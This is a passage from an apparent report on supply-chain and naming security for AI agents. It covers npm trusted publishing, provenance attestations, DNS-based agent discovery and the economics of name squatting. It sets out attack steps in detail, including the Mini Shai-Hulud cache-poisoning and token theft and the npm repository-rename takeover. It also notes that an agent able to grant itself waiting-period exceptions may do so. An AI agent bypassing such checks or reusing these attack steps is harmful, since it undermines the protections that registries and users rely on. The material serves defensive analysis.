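- Origin: particular source code and a particular build process produced the thing behind the name.
- Safety: that thing does no harm.

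Software can check fairly well who controls a name, but it is less reliable at checking where the material published under it came from. Neither check establishes safety, because a criminal can register a name legitimately and produce malware through a normal build process.

### Proving control of a domain

Suppose Quillmere, the imaginary insurer, wants a certificate for quillmere.com. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue the certificates behind secure web connections, often use the same kind of check as Maven Central. The authority gives Quillmere a random code, Quillmere adds it to the domain's DNS settings, and the authority looks it up there. A match shows that Quillmere controls the domain, because nobody else should be able to change those settings. The authority then signs a certificate that links quillmere.com to a public key. Quillmere's server keeps the matching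 private key and uses it to prove to each connecting browser or agent that it is a server for quillmere.com.

The check proves control of the domain only at that moment. Certificates expire because the domain may later lapse or change hands. Since March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has limited new certificates to 200 days.

The check also does not show that the domain's holder is the company the name suggests. The stranger who registered quillmerebenefits.com controls that domain, so a certificate authority will issue a valid certificate for it, and an agent that guesses the address will connect securely to a site run by a thief.

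### How trusted publishing works

Package registries traditionally let automated scripts publish with a token, which works like a long password. Anyone who steals a token can publish until its owner cancels it. Trusted publishing avoids storing such a secret. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how npm does this for projects on GitHub:

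1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, or project folder, may publish the package. The maintainer also names the workflow, a file of automated steps that GitHub runs.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that records the repository and the workflow.
3. npm checks the signature and compares the token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a credential that expires within minutes, and the workflow uses it to publish.

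Trusted publishing ties a package to a workflow, not to a person, so anyone who can run or change the workflow may be able to publish. PyPI's *Security model* warns that, by default, anyone who can freely change a repository's code can also change its publishing workflow. PyPI recommends designating people who must approve each run. Removing a departing maintainer from a PyPI project doesn't remove the trusted publishers they set up, so the project has to review those separately.

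### How a provenance attestation works

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Since July 2025 npm's publishing tool has created one by default with trusted publishing, except for private repositories, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). The process continues from the identity token:

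1. The workflow builds the package and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It prepares a statement with the fingerprint, the repository, the workflow and the branch, which is the line of development the code came from.
3. It shows its identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate to sign the statement with.
4. npm publishes the signed statement alongside the package, and anyone can check that the two match.

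An impostor can do all this too, but the attestation will name the impostor's repository. The check is therefore useful only to someone who knows which repository to expect. A company that has installed the same package for years can look up the repository once and reject attestations that name any other. An agent that has just invented a package name has no expected repository to compare against, so it may take a squatter's valid attestation as a sign that the package is safe.

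### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The malicious TanStack versions had the right names and scope, and valid attestations.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this happened. SLSA is a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering. The attackers never forged a signature:

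1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow automatically ran the proposed code with the real project's privileges.
2. That code put tampered files in a cache, a store that different workflows share to save time.
3. TanStack's release workflow later loaded those files. The attackers' code then read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish.

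Every detail in the attestations was accurate. GitHub's machines had run TanStack's own release workflow from its main branch. An agent that checked all of those details against what it expected would still have installed the malware.

SLSA says that npm's attestations meet its Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and signed provenance. Build Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing key. SLSA argues that a service meeting Level 3 would have stopped this attack. The argument is convincing because the attackers relied on what Level 3 forbids, though SLSA has an interest in defending its framework. Level 3 still can't show that the source code is harmless. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

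Other checks could have exposed the attack. Both workflow runs that published the malware ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught it within minutes. Standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run failed. An independent group could also have rebuilt the packages from TanStack's source code on clean machines. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning the same code always produces the same file, a tampered package won't match the rebuilt one.

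A stricter check of the attestation could have helped in another case. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages on npm, again with valid attestations. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how npm accepted the right workflow filename on any branch, and the attackers used a throwaway one. The attestations recorded that branch, but nobody checked it. A rule that accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the Red Hat packages but not TanStack's.

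Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that in September 2026 the security firm CloudSEK linked the GHAPPIER campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance. Attestations still expose an impostor who can't publish from the real project's repository, and they show investigators which workflow to examine. But an agent shouldn't treat a valid signature as permission to run the code.

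### The repository names behind the npm flaw

In October 2026 the security firm Bloom disclosed a flaw that let an attacker publish someone else's npm package without stealing anything. The attack was possible because a name in a different namespace could be reused.

GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and a name made up of the owner's account name and the project name, such as quillmere/forms. Both parts of the name can change. GitHub's identity tokens contained the number and the name, but when a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded only the name.

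Suppose Quillmere authorised quillmere/forms to publish an npm package and then renamed its GitHub account. An attacker could claim the old account name, create a repository called forms, and add a workflow with the expected filename. GitHub would correctly confirm that the workflow belonged to quillmere/forms, and npm would let the attacker publish. The attestation would also give the expected repository name, so an agent that compared only names would find nothing wrong.

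Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. The count excludes repositories that people copied so often that GitHub had retired their names. The average package had several hundred downloads a month, so the total reflects many small packages rather than a few famous ones. Bloom tested the attack on its own packages, and nobody knows whether criminals have used it.

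The attack worked only on a trusted publisher that the maintainer had set up but never used. npm switched to the permanent number after the first successful release from the repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also tied older, already used settings to the permanent number.

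Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but announced the fix only on October 2. A new trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, which leaves an attacker little time to claim an abandoned name. PyPI had a more direct defence. As PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains, PyPI checks the repository owner's permanent ID number, so a stranger who takes over an old account name fails the check because their number is different.

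Bloom, which sells protection against this kind of risk, argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. It also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, according to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. This shows that agents use such packages, but "exposed" doesn't mean the package contained malware.

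### Checking safety separately

npm now offers a way to separate permission to submit a package from permission to release it. With a stage-only token, a workflow can submit a new version, but a maintainer must approve it with a second proof of identity, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). The maintainer can approve it only after npm has finished a malware scan, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes.

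This adds a judgement about the code, which neither control nor provenance supplies. A thief with a stage-only token can't release malware alone, but can still change which existing version npm treats as the latest, and might send users back to one with a known weakness. Scans can also miss new malware, and a busy maintainer may approve a release without reading it. Stage-only tokens are optional, though from January 2027 npm plans to stop direct publishing with tokens that bypass the second proof of identity.

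### Looking up an agent with DNS-AID

An agent may need to contact another company's agent, for example to file an insurance claim. It needs to know where that agent is, what it can do, which protocol it uses and how to recognise it. Several groups want to put this information in the DNS.

One proposal is DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID). Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, and Williams (2026), in *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, outline its parts. If Quillmere named its claims agent claims.quillmere.com, a lookup would go roughly like this:

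1. The customer's agent asks the DNS for the service record of claims.quillmere.com.
2. The record gives the address to connect to. It can also point to a description of what the claims agent does and include that description's fingerprint.
3. The customer's agent checks the record's signature using DNSSEC, a system in which each level of the DNS vouches for the keys of the level below.
4. It fetches the description and compares it with the fingerprint.
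5. It asks the DNS for another record, which specifies the certificate that the server should present.
6. It connects and checks that the certificate matches.

An attacker who intercepts the connection can't easily substitute another server, because the signed records would expose the change. But DNS-AID starts from the domain name, so if the customer's agent guesses quillmereclaims.com instead, and a squatter owns it, every check can succeed with the squatter's records.

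### The same lookup with the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) also starts from a domain name but adds a registry and a public log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, promotes it. In Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, the company summarises the process as register, resolve, verify and connect. Quillmere would first register its claims agent with an ANS registry, giving its address and public key. A later lookup would involve these steps:

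1. The customer's agent looks up the domain part of the claims agent's ANS name.
2. It reads further DNS records, including text records that point to the agent's registration and the proof behind it.
3. It contacts the ANS registry for the registration details, such as the address and capabilities.
4. It checks a proof that the registration appears in a transparency log, a public list designed to make secret changes detectable.
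5. It connects and checks that the server's certificate matches the expected one.

The log could help an agent notice that a familiar name has a new key or a recent registration, which an ordinary DNS lookup doesn't show. But the agent has to make more lookups and rely on more parties. If the registry is unavailable, the customer's agent may be unable to finish the check even though Quillmere's own server works.

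### Verisign's two new records

Verisign, which runs the .com registry, proposes putting everything needed for a first connection to an agent in one DNS record. The record, which Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues call AIDISCA in *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, would hold the agent's protocol, general capabilities, address and certificate details. A second record type, AIINDEX, would list where a domain publishes its agents, so a visitor to quillmere.com could find the claims agent without knowing its exact name.

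DNS-AID and ANS spread this information over several places, whereas Verisign's design needs one DNS query once the client knows the agent's name. Using published web services and tools for AI agents, Seethiraju and colleagues estimated that the single record would take 1,026 bytes, including signatures, which is within the practical limit of 1,232 bytes for one DNS message.

The estimate allows 494 characters for an agent's capabilities, which is enough for most of the tool servers the study examined, but not all. The largest 5% needed at least 572 characters, and the largest 1% needed at least 1,918. Lists that long wouldn't fit in one message and would need a slower connection or a shorter summary. Only 22% of the servers in the sample had a tool list that the researchers could detect, and tool servers are only a stand-in for agents. The study measured size, not speed, so it doesn't show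 how much time one query would save.

Verisign has offered a royalty-free licence for the design, which removes one obstacle to using it. Verisign would still benefit if the design succeeded, because it earns a fee for every .com name.

### How the MCP Registry checks names

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. The official MCP Registry, a public directory of the programs that provide them (MCP servers), already uses a simpler version of domain-based naming, with a rule similar to Maven Central's. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account quillmere can publish names beginning with io.github.quillmere/. For names beginning with com.quillmere/, the publisher must prove control of quillmere.com through a DNS record or a file on its website.

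In the DNS version, the publisher puts a public key in the domain's settings and signs its login with the matching private key. The MCP registry stores descriptions and links, while the code usually stays on a package registry such as npm or PyPI. For these packages, the MCP registry also checks that the package itself contains the name of its MCP listing, which stops somebody from listing Quillmere's real package under their own name.

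Directories need such checks because impostors already post listings in them. FakeGit listings impersonated AI tools in public directories, where people and agents look for software they don't yet know. The MCP Registry's rule would stop an impostor who doesn't control the domain from using com.quillmere/, but not from opening a GitHub account called quillmere-tools and writing a convincing description. Such a rule also applies only where a directory enforces it, as ClawHub's unprotected official scopes showed.

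### A domain ending for agents

A group called Agent Community wants a more ambitious solution, a new domain ending, .agent. It compares this to .edu, which is restricted to educational institutions. A .agent name would mean that the agent has a real, accountable operator verified through the group's process. The group reports 29,560 members and planned to submit a community application to ICANN before the deadline of August 12, 2026. The evaluation fee is $227,000.

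If several applicants want the same ending, a community applicant can ask an independent panel to score its bid. It needs 12 of 16 points to win priority:

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Whether the community is established | 6 |
| How closely the ending fits the community | 4 |
| Registration policies | 2 |
| Support from the community | 4 |

A bid could therefore win priority with no points for its registration policies, which would determine whether a .agent name deserves trust. If no community bid reaches 12 points, the dispute can go to an auction, and the winner might have quite different plans.

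Verification also wouldn't settle who deserves an attractive name. The group gives legal.agent as an example for an AI legal expert, but thousands of honest law firms could qualify for it. People who pre-register may receive early consideration, which would restore some of the advantage of arriving first. The group acknowledges that even a successful application would take years. It also promotes a specification for finding agents through ordinary domains, and that specification doesn't need ICANN's approval.

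### What DAWN will and won't standardise

Faced with so many incompatible proposals, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, considered forming a group on agent discovery. It held a meeting in Vienna on July 21, 2026, and the minutes (IETF, 2026) show wide disagreement about what problem the group should solve.

Eric Rescorla asked whether the group needed to support queries to the whole internet, such as who could translate French into English, and doubted that this was plausible. Jonathan Rosenberg called global discovery unsolvable and wanted to work on discovery within a single organisation. Jari Arkko suggested starting with the case where an agent looks for something offered by a known and trusted party.

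Participants also disagreed about whether the group should address trust. Usama Sardar argued that leaving it out made little sense, because some agents found at internet scale would be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the meeting, insisted on a narrow scope and feared that the group would try to "boil the ocean". The choice of the DNS was disputed too. Rescorla called it a "comically premature question", and Steven Mih pointed out that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to make their operators second-class citizens.

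At the end, Vyncke was unsure whether the IETF would create a group, but three months later it did. The group's charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), or DAWN, covers finding agents on a local network, within an organisation, and between parties that already have a trust relationship. An agent might look for all the agents in a shop or all those that example.org offers its customers. The group will define the minimum public information about an agent and a way to retrieve it unaltered. It will consider the DNS but doesn't have to use it.

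The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, listing their capabilities in detail, managing their identities and deciding which ones to trust, though it does cover securing the information that the parties exchange. The narrow scope makes the work more likely to succeed, since companies can agree on how to exchange a signed record without agreeing on what makes an agent trustworthy. But an agent that has never dealt with Quillmere will still need another way to find the right domain, and squatters can intervene at that step. The charter leaves room for a later group to take up the excluded subjects.

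### Should agents' names depend on domains?

Domains have a clear advantage over a new directory because they already work across companies. Only one party can hold quillmere.com at a time, and millions of organisations already have a domain that their customers know. Quillmere could move its claims agent to another AI company and change the address in its DNS settings without asking customers to learn a new name. A private directory might charge for prominent listings or remove a competitor. Williams, who helped write DNS-AID and works for Infoblox, which sells DNS services, argues that domains let organisations advertise their agents without accepting such rules.

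Domains also come with existing institutions, including ICANN, registrars and procedures for reporting abuse. Williams counts the UDRP among these advantages, but it is slow and doesn't cover a fraudulent agent whose domain contains nobody's trademark, so calling it a universal takedown process, as Williams does, is too generous.

Agent names based on domains would also inherit decades of squatting. People who registered attractive words long ago would control the matching agent names, and squatters could register the domains that AI models tend to invent. Companies that already have a domain would not need to rush for new ones under any of the three DNS proposals, because one domain can hold any number of agents. GoDaddy's comparison of more than a billion expected agents with about 350 million registered domains is therefore a poor guide to how many new domains agents will need.

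The expense and work of keeping a domain matter more to individuals and small projects. A domain usually costs only a few dollars a year, but the holder also has to renew it, protect the account and configure the records correctly. DNSSEC adds more work, and most .com domains still don't use it. A volunteer with a free GitHub account can publish under io.github in the MCP Registry without buying or maintaining a domain, though GitHub then controls the name. AGNTCY, a Cisco-led project with more than 65 supporting organisations, avoids domains. Its directory identifies entries by their content, and it uses cryptographic keys for identity. A key is free and belongs only to its holder, but unlike quillmere.com, it is meaningless to a customer until someone links it to the company.

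Privacy is another objection. If Quillmere publishes an index of its agents, competitors can learn what it is automating and attackers get a list of targets. Seethiraju and colleagues suggest protecting the connection when capabilities aren't meant to be public. Encryption would stop an eavesdropper from reading the response, but a stranger could still query the service unless it also checked who was asking. Quillmere could publish one general contact agent in the DNS and reveal the others only to customers who have logged in.

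People may also assume that an agent with a proven identity is honest. GoDaddy's presentation describes a family that pays an AI travel agent for a holiday and arrives at the airport to find that there are no tickets and the agent has disappeared. ANS could prove that the travel agent belonged to a particular domain and hadn't changed its key. But a fraudster could have registered that domain, obtained a certificate and given the agent an impeccable record. A legal duty to verify registrants might help the police find the fraudster afterwards. Before paying, the family's own agent would need different evidence, such as an airline's confirmation of the booking.

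## Would prices, limits or waiting periods reduce squatting?

A fraudster can pass an identity check for the price of a domain. A registry could also make squatting less profitable by charging for names, limiting how many one account can register, or imposing a waiting period before anyone can install a package under a new name. It could apply these rules automatically, without deciding who deserves a name.

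### The squatter's sum

If a squatter holds N names that each cost c a year and bring in g a year on average, the annual profit is N × (g − c). Squatting is therefore profitable when g exceeds c, and the number of names affects only the size of the profit or loss. Anyone who finds a profitable kind of name has a reason to register thousands.

In a made-up example, a squatter holds 1,000 package names. One earns $500 a year and the others earn nothing, so g is 50 cents. On a free registry, the squatter makes $500 a year. If each name costs $10 a year, the squatter pays $10,000 and loses $9,500.

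The same fee would cost a volunteer with 40 packages $400 a year, for work that may earn nothing. A squatter who can predict which name will succeed can register only that one and keep $490. A fee therefore works best against people who register many names hoping one succeeds, and less well against an attacker with a specific target. AI models make such targets easier to find. At $10 each, registering the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented would cost $1,040 a year.

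An annual fee also means that if a volunteer stops paying, the name lapses and a stranger can take it over. A one-off fee avoids this, but it lets a squatter hold a name forever after a single payment.

### How a 20-cent charge ended domain tasting

Until 2008, speculators could try out a .com name for free, because a registrar that deleted a new name within five days got its fee back. Speculators used programs to register millions of names, put advertisements on them, and return the ones that didn't attract enough visitors. In the sum, c was zero for five days, which was long enough for the speculator to estimate g. Experts warned that more than 99% of new registrations were purely speculative, according to ICANN (2009).

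ICANN started charging registrars for these deletions in July 2008. Each month a registrar could still delete 50 names for free, or 10% of its net new registrations if that was more. Each further deletion cost 20 cents, and from April 2009 most registries charged the full price of the name. *The End of Domain Tasting*, ICANN's report on the results, gives the example of a registrar that registers 1,000 names and deletes 300. It keeps 700, so it gets 70 free deletions and pays for 230.

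| Month | Charge per extra deletion | Cost to the registrar in the example | Deletions across all registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | $0 | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | $46.00 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | $1,552.50 | 58,218 |

Deletions fell by 84% in the first month and by 99.7% overall. The timing suggests that the charge caused the fall, although before-and-after figures can mislead. Deletions dropped as soon as the charge was introduced and again when it was raised. The small .asia and .mobi registries, which introduced the higher charge a month late, provide a rough comparison. Their deletions were unusually high in April 2009. Deletions on .mobi had risen from 587 in July 2008 to 5,007, while those on .com had fallen from about 2.5 million to 37,519.

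The free allowance protected registrars whose customers had made mistakes. But squatting continued, because the charge didn't make keeping a name more expensive.

### Namecoin

Namecoin, launched in 2011, is a naming system in which names are almost free and nobody settles disputes. It records names ending in .bit on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner. Registering a name initially cost 50 namecoins, the system's own currency, and the price halved about every two months until it reached zero. After that, registrants paid only a tiny transaction fee and had to renew about every 250 days.

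*An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design* (Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, 2015) examined about 120,000 .bit names. Only 9,354 were set up to lead anywhere, and 5,374 of those responded. Three squatters held 4,629 of the names that responded. After removing duplicates, error pages and nearly empty sites, the researchers had 222 names left, only 28 of which had content that wasn't also available at an ordinary domain.

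The figure of 28 is a little low, because a company that uses a .bit name as a second address for its website isn't squatting. But even 222 is only about 0.2% of the total. Kalodner and colleagues also looked for signs that squatters were selling names to people who would use them, and found at most about 250 such sales in Namecoin's history.

They concluded that the fees were "far too low to deter squatters". That is probably true, but low fees can't be the whole explanation. People needed special software to open a .bit site, and registering a name meant downloading 1.6 gigabytes of data and buying namecoins, so few people wanted the names. An identity service called OneName ran on the same blockchain and even paid its users' fees, yet it had about 20,000 distinct, properly completed entries. Its names were less valuable because people usually found a profile through a link and didn't need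 to remember its name. Cheap names attract squatters mainly when somebody might later pay a lot for them.

### Rents on the Ethereum Name Service

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) has tried both deposits and rent. Its names end in .eth and mostly stand for accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, so someone can send money to alice.eth without copying a long string of characters. From 2017 ENS auctioned names, and winners paid a deposit that they could get back after a year if they gave up the name. The deposit was 0.01 ether, then a few dollars or less, for nearly 93% of the names. In 2019 ENS switched to annual rent. A name with five or more characters now costs $5 a year, one with four costs $160, and one with three costs $640. Short names cost more because there are far fewer of them.

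Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Challenges in Decentralized Name Management* that one account registered more than 40,000 .eth names in the auction period but held none by 2021. Keeping them would have cost at least $200,000 a year in rent. The researchers also looked for accounts that held the names of several unrelated brands, and found that such names made up 2.3% of active .eth names. An earlier study put the share of obvious squatting on Namecoin at more than 30%.

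The 2.3% is probably too low. Another figure in the same paper implies about 4.4%, and neither includes misspellings. Adding those brings the total to roughly 13%, though some may be coincidences, because the researchers compared .eth names with 764 million possible variants. Counting every name held by a suspected squatter gives 56%, which is surely too high. Rent seems to have driven out the largest hoarders, but many smaller ones stayed.

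It also left lapsed names behind. Xia and colleagues found 22,716 expired names that still had account details attached to them or to their subdomains. A stranger who registered one of these names could receive money meant for the previous holder.

ENS discourages people from grabbing expired names by adding a surcharge that falls over time. In 2020 it started at $2,000 and fell to zero over 28 days. Most buyers waited, and about 72% of the names sold with a surcharge were bought on August 29, just before it ended. In the next version of ENS, the surcharge would start at about $100 million and halve every day for 21 days, according to ENS's *ETH Registrar*. This makes speed less important, because whoever is willing to pay the most can buy first, even if that person is a thief.

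Recurring fees deter squatting only if they keep up with what names are worth. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in *Should there be demand-based recurring fees on ENS domains?* (2022) that registering all 8,938 five-letter words in a Scrabble dictionary as ENS domains for a century would cost about $4.5 million. About 40% of them were for sale or had already been sold on a single marketplace. The transaction costs that squatters also have to pay fell by 99% in a year, according to The Block's *ENS Labs scraps Namechain L2, shifts ENSv2 fully to Ethereum mainnet* (2026).

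ENS DAO's *[EP 6.43] [Social] ENSv2 Pricing*, a proposal to the holders of ENS's voting tokens, would raise the annual rent from $5 to $8 but give discounts for paying in advance. Six years would cost $27, or $4.50 a year, so a squatter who paid for six years at once would pay less per year than today.

### The Harberger tax

A stronger remedy is the self-assessed tax named after the economist Arnold Harberger. The holder of a name declares a price, pays a percentage of it every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At a rate of 0.5%, a squatter asking $50,000 for a name would owe $250 a year. Declaring a lower price would reduce the tax but let anyone buy the name at that price.

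This addresses a weakness in the usual argument that speculators pass names on to the people who value them most. A company's name often has only one natural buyer. Suppose the squatter knows only that this buyer would pay between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The most profitable price is $50, but half the time the buyer won't pay that. The name then goes unused, even though the buyer wants it and the squatter has no use for it.

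But Buterin concluded that the tax was a bad idea for names, because a scammer might be willing to pay more for coinbase.eth than Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The scammer could then collect money from people who trusted the name.

A forced sale would be even more dangerous for a package. A volunteer who can afford $10 a year could declare a price of only $2,000. An attacker could pay that, publish a malicious update, and reach every project that automatically installs the newest version. Declaring a price of $1 million would cost the volunteer $5,000 a year. The price reflects what the name is worth to its holder, but most of the harm would fall on the projects that depend on the package.

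Forced sale also makes censorship easier. Kalodner and colleagues note that an opponent of WikiLeaks can't buy in advance every name WikiLeaks might use. If holders must sell, the opponent can wait until WikiLeaks picks a name and then buy it.

Buterin's milder alternative lets the holder refuse to sell. If a bid stays open for about four weeks and the holder rejects it, the annual fee rises in line with the bid, perhaps up to a fixed limit. With a limit of $640 a year, a holder could guarantee ten years of ownership for $6,400. Anyone who bids high just to harass the holder risks having to buy the name. This scheme protects the owner of a .eth name reasonably well, but it wouldn't protect a package's users, because an underpaid maintainer might accept a bid.

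### Bulk registration by software

Publishing to package registries is free, and software has made it very easy to do in bulk. On crates.io, 820 packages have names beginning with use-, and one account published 809 of them in 2026. Another publisher has put 2,505 copies of other people's MCP servers on PyPI, under names beginning with iflow-mcp-, and 5,184 more on npm.

Bulk publishing isn't always squatting. The npm copies are in the publisher's own scope, so they don't take names anyone else could have used. PyPI has 1,999 packages with names beginning with topsis-, apparently because a university course has students publish one as an assignment. The counts don't show how many of the packages work.

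Agents can now buy domains too. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which also sells domains, released a test version of a service that lets software search for a name, check its price and register it. Cloudflare (2026) says it works in "agent-driven workflows". In an example from Domain Name Wire's *Cloudflare launches domain registration API* (2026), the agent suggests names for a project, and the user picks one and approves the purchase. webhosting.today's *AI agents can now register domains* (2026) reports that the payment and contact details come from the user's account.

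Cloudflare has since worked with the payments company Stripe to let an agent create a Cloudflare account, start a subscription and register a domain. A person must accept the terms of service, but Cloudflare says "no human steps are otherwise required". Cloudflare still passes on the registry's price for the domain. These services mainly remove work, which squatters have always had to put in as well as money.

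### Can limits per account hold?

crates.io lets an account publish five new packages at once and then one every ten minutes. That adds up to 144 a day, so an account could publish 809 packages in under a week. The limit is more useful against sudden attacks. At the pace that the user cratesio set in 2018, an account could register about 1,800 names in an hour. Today's limit would allow about 11.

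A cap on the total number of names per account is easier to get around. If an account costs a to create and can hold L names, the cap adds only a/L to the cost of each name. If creating an account takes ten cents' worth of effort and the cap is 100 names, that adds a tenth of a cent per name. To add $10 per name, the account would have to cost $1,000. A lower cap would add more per name, but it would soon restrict the volunteer with 40 packages, and it would restrict Google even sooner.

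Squatters already spread names across accounts. Namecoin users commonly kept each name at a separate address, which made it hard to tell how many names any one person held. In April 2024, when the tea.xyz project was promising cryptocurrency to open-source developers, npm gained a series of scopes with random-looking names, each holding 1,500 to 1,900 packages. If npm had limited the number of packages per scope, whoever created those scopes could probably have created more of them.

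ICANN's free allowance for deletions held up better because it applied to registrars, and becoming an accredited registrar is slow and expensive. A package registry could make accounts harder to replace by requiring a payment card or proof of identity before an account registers, for example, its hundredth name. This would spare most volunteers, though a squatter with stolen cards might still get through. Xia and colleagues found that ten addresses had held about 18% of all .eth names at some point. They suggest that blocking a few addresses would complicate squatting, even if the squatters moved to new ones.

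### Waiting periods

A cooldown is a waiting period before a newly registered name or newly published version is trusted. The main registry for Julia, a programming language used mainly in science, has a three-day cooldown before it automatically accepts a new package, and anyone can object during that time. A participant in the forum thread *The present and the future of package registration* wrote that abuse was "pretty minimal" even under a very liberal policy. Julia is a much smaller target than npm or PyPI, so its record doesn't show how well a three-day wait would work there.

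Users can set their own waiting periods. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can ignore versions younger than a chosen age. uv, a Python package installer, can ignore files uploaded after a chosen date. Some DNS filtering services, such as NextDNS, can block domains registered within the past 30 days.

Waiting helps only if someone inspects new names during the wait. If everybody waits a week and nobody inspects them, the same people install the same malware a week later, and the squatter loses only time. If inspectors remove a share q of malicious names before the wait ends, the squatter's average gain falls from g to (1 − q) × g.

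In package registries, security companies' scanners usually download new packages as soon as they appear, so discovering malware doesn't depend on careless users installing it first. PyPI handles most malware reports within a day of receiving them, but a report may come some time after the package appears, so waiting several days is safer than waiting one.

A waiting period protects less against a patient attacker. The stranger who took over pingdomv3 first published a harmless version, which would have passed any check on the age of the name. A minimum age for each version would have delayed the malicious update, but an ordinary scan could still have missed it because its hidden code ran only on machines that looked like build servers. The fake UAE bank domain was 11 months old when Unit 42's models produced the same name, so a 30-day block would have expired by then.

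Waiting periods also cause problems. Anyone who blocks new domains would be unable to reach a new business for a month, and installers need exceptions so that urgent security fixes arrive on time. An agent that can grant itself an exception may do so whenever an installation fails.

Inspection and a small charge work better together than either alone. In the earlier illustration, if inspectors removed 90% of the squatter's names in time, the average gain would fall from 50 cents to 5. On a free registry the squatter would still make $50 from 1,000 names. A one-off charge of ten cents per name would turn that profit into a loss, while the volunteer with 40 packages would pay only $4. Card fees would use up a payment that small, so a registry would do better to give everyone a free allowance, as ICANN did, and bill only the accounts that exceed it.

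### Who pays for a free registry?

Inspection and downloads both cost money. GitHub pays for npm, and Sonatype pays for Maven Central. PyPI relies on the Python Software Foundation and on donated services, including bandwidth from the network company Fastly. These sponsors pay for companies' repeat downloads, while the companies usually pay the registry nothing.

Charging for names could raise a lot of money. ENS has built an endowment of about $65 million from its registration fees, according to The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026). At $10 a year, PyPI's 912,665 packages would bring in about $9 million if every owner paid. Many wouldn't, and PyPI would have to decide what to do with hundreds of thousands of unpaid names that other software might still use.

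Charging the heaviest downloaders would avoid that problem. Since a small share of addresses uses most of Maven Central's bandwidth, a registry could bill a fairly small number of large companies and leave volunteers alone. The fees wouldn't deter squatters directly, because squatters upload packages but download few. But the fees could pay for the inspectors who make a waiting period worthwhile. They would also give companies a reason to keep copies on their own servers, reducing the load on the registry.

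## Who should make the rules and do the checking?

Inspectors can work outside the registry. Suppose an agent at Quillmere, the imaginary insurer, invents a package name that resembles a popular project's, and installs malware because a squatter has already registered that name. Four parties could have prevented this. PyPI could have refused the squatter's package, the AI company could have made its agent check the name, Quillmere could have blocked every package it hadn't approved, and the popular project could have registered the name first.

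Quillmere suffers most of the damage, so the other three have less reason to pay for checks. But they may be able to check better or more cheaply.

### Checks by the registry

Only the registry handles every new name. If PyPI rejects a malicious package, it protects all its users at once, including a student with an old installer and an agent from a company unknown to PyPI.

The main objection to reviewing every new project is the workload. PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 21,700 hours a year, or roughly 13 full-time staff. Before PyPI hired its first support specialist, it had fallen many months behind on a few hundred name requests. Reviewing only suspicious names, as crates.io does, would take about 330 hours a year. But crates.io's name check at first missed more malicious crates than it caught.

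Registrars currently have 15 days to check the format of a new domain holder's details and have the holder confirm an email address or phone number. In October 2026 the governments that advise ICANN asked that registrars finish both checks before the domain starts working, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The governments cited studies that associate earlier checks with less abuse.

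Registrars that check early may also be more careful in other ways, so the timing may not explain the whole difference. But a malicious domain can do its damage in much less than 15 days, so a later check is often useless. Neither check would stop a thief who uses a throwaway email address.

### Training models not to invent names

An AI company can fix the mistake at its source. An improved model helps everyone who uses it, whichever registry they install from, without slowing their work. The company also earns money from the tool that makes the mistake, which is a good reason for it to pay for the fix.

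Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested a repair they call adaptive unlearning:

1. The model writes code for a programming task and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program compares each name with a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Further training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely.
4. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

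The training tries to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

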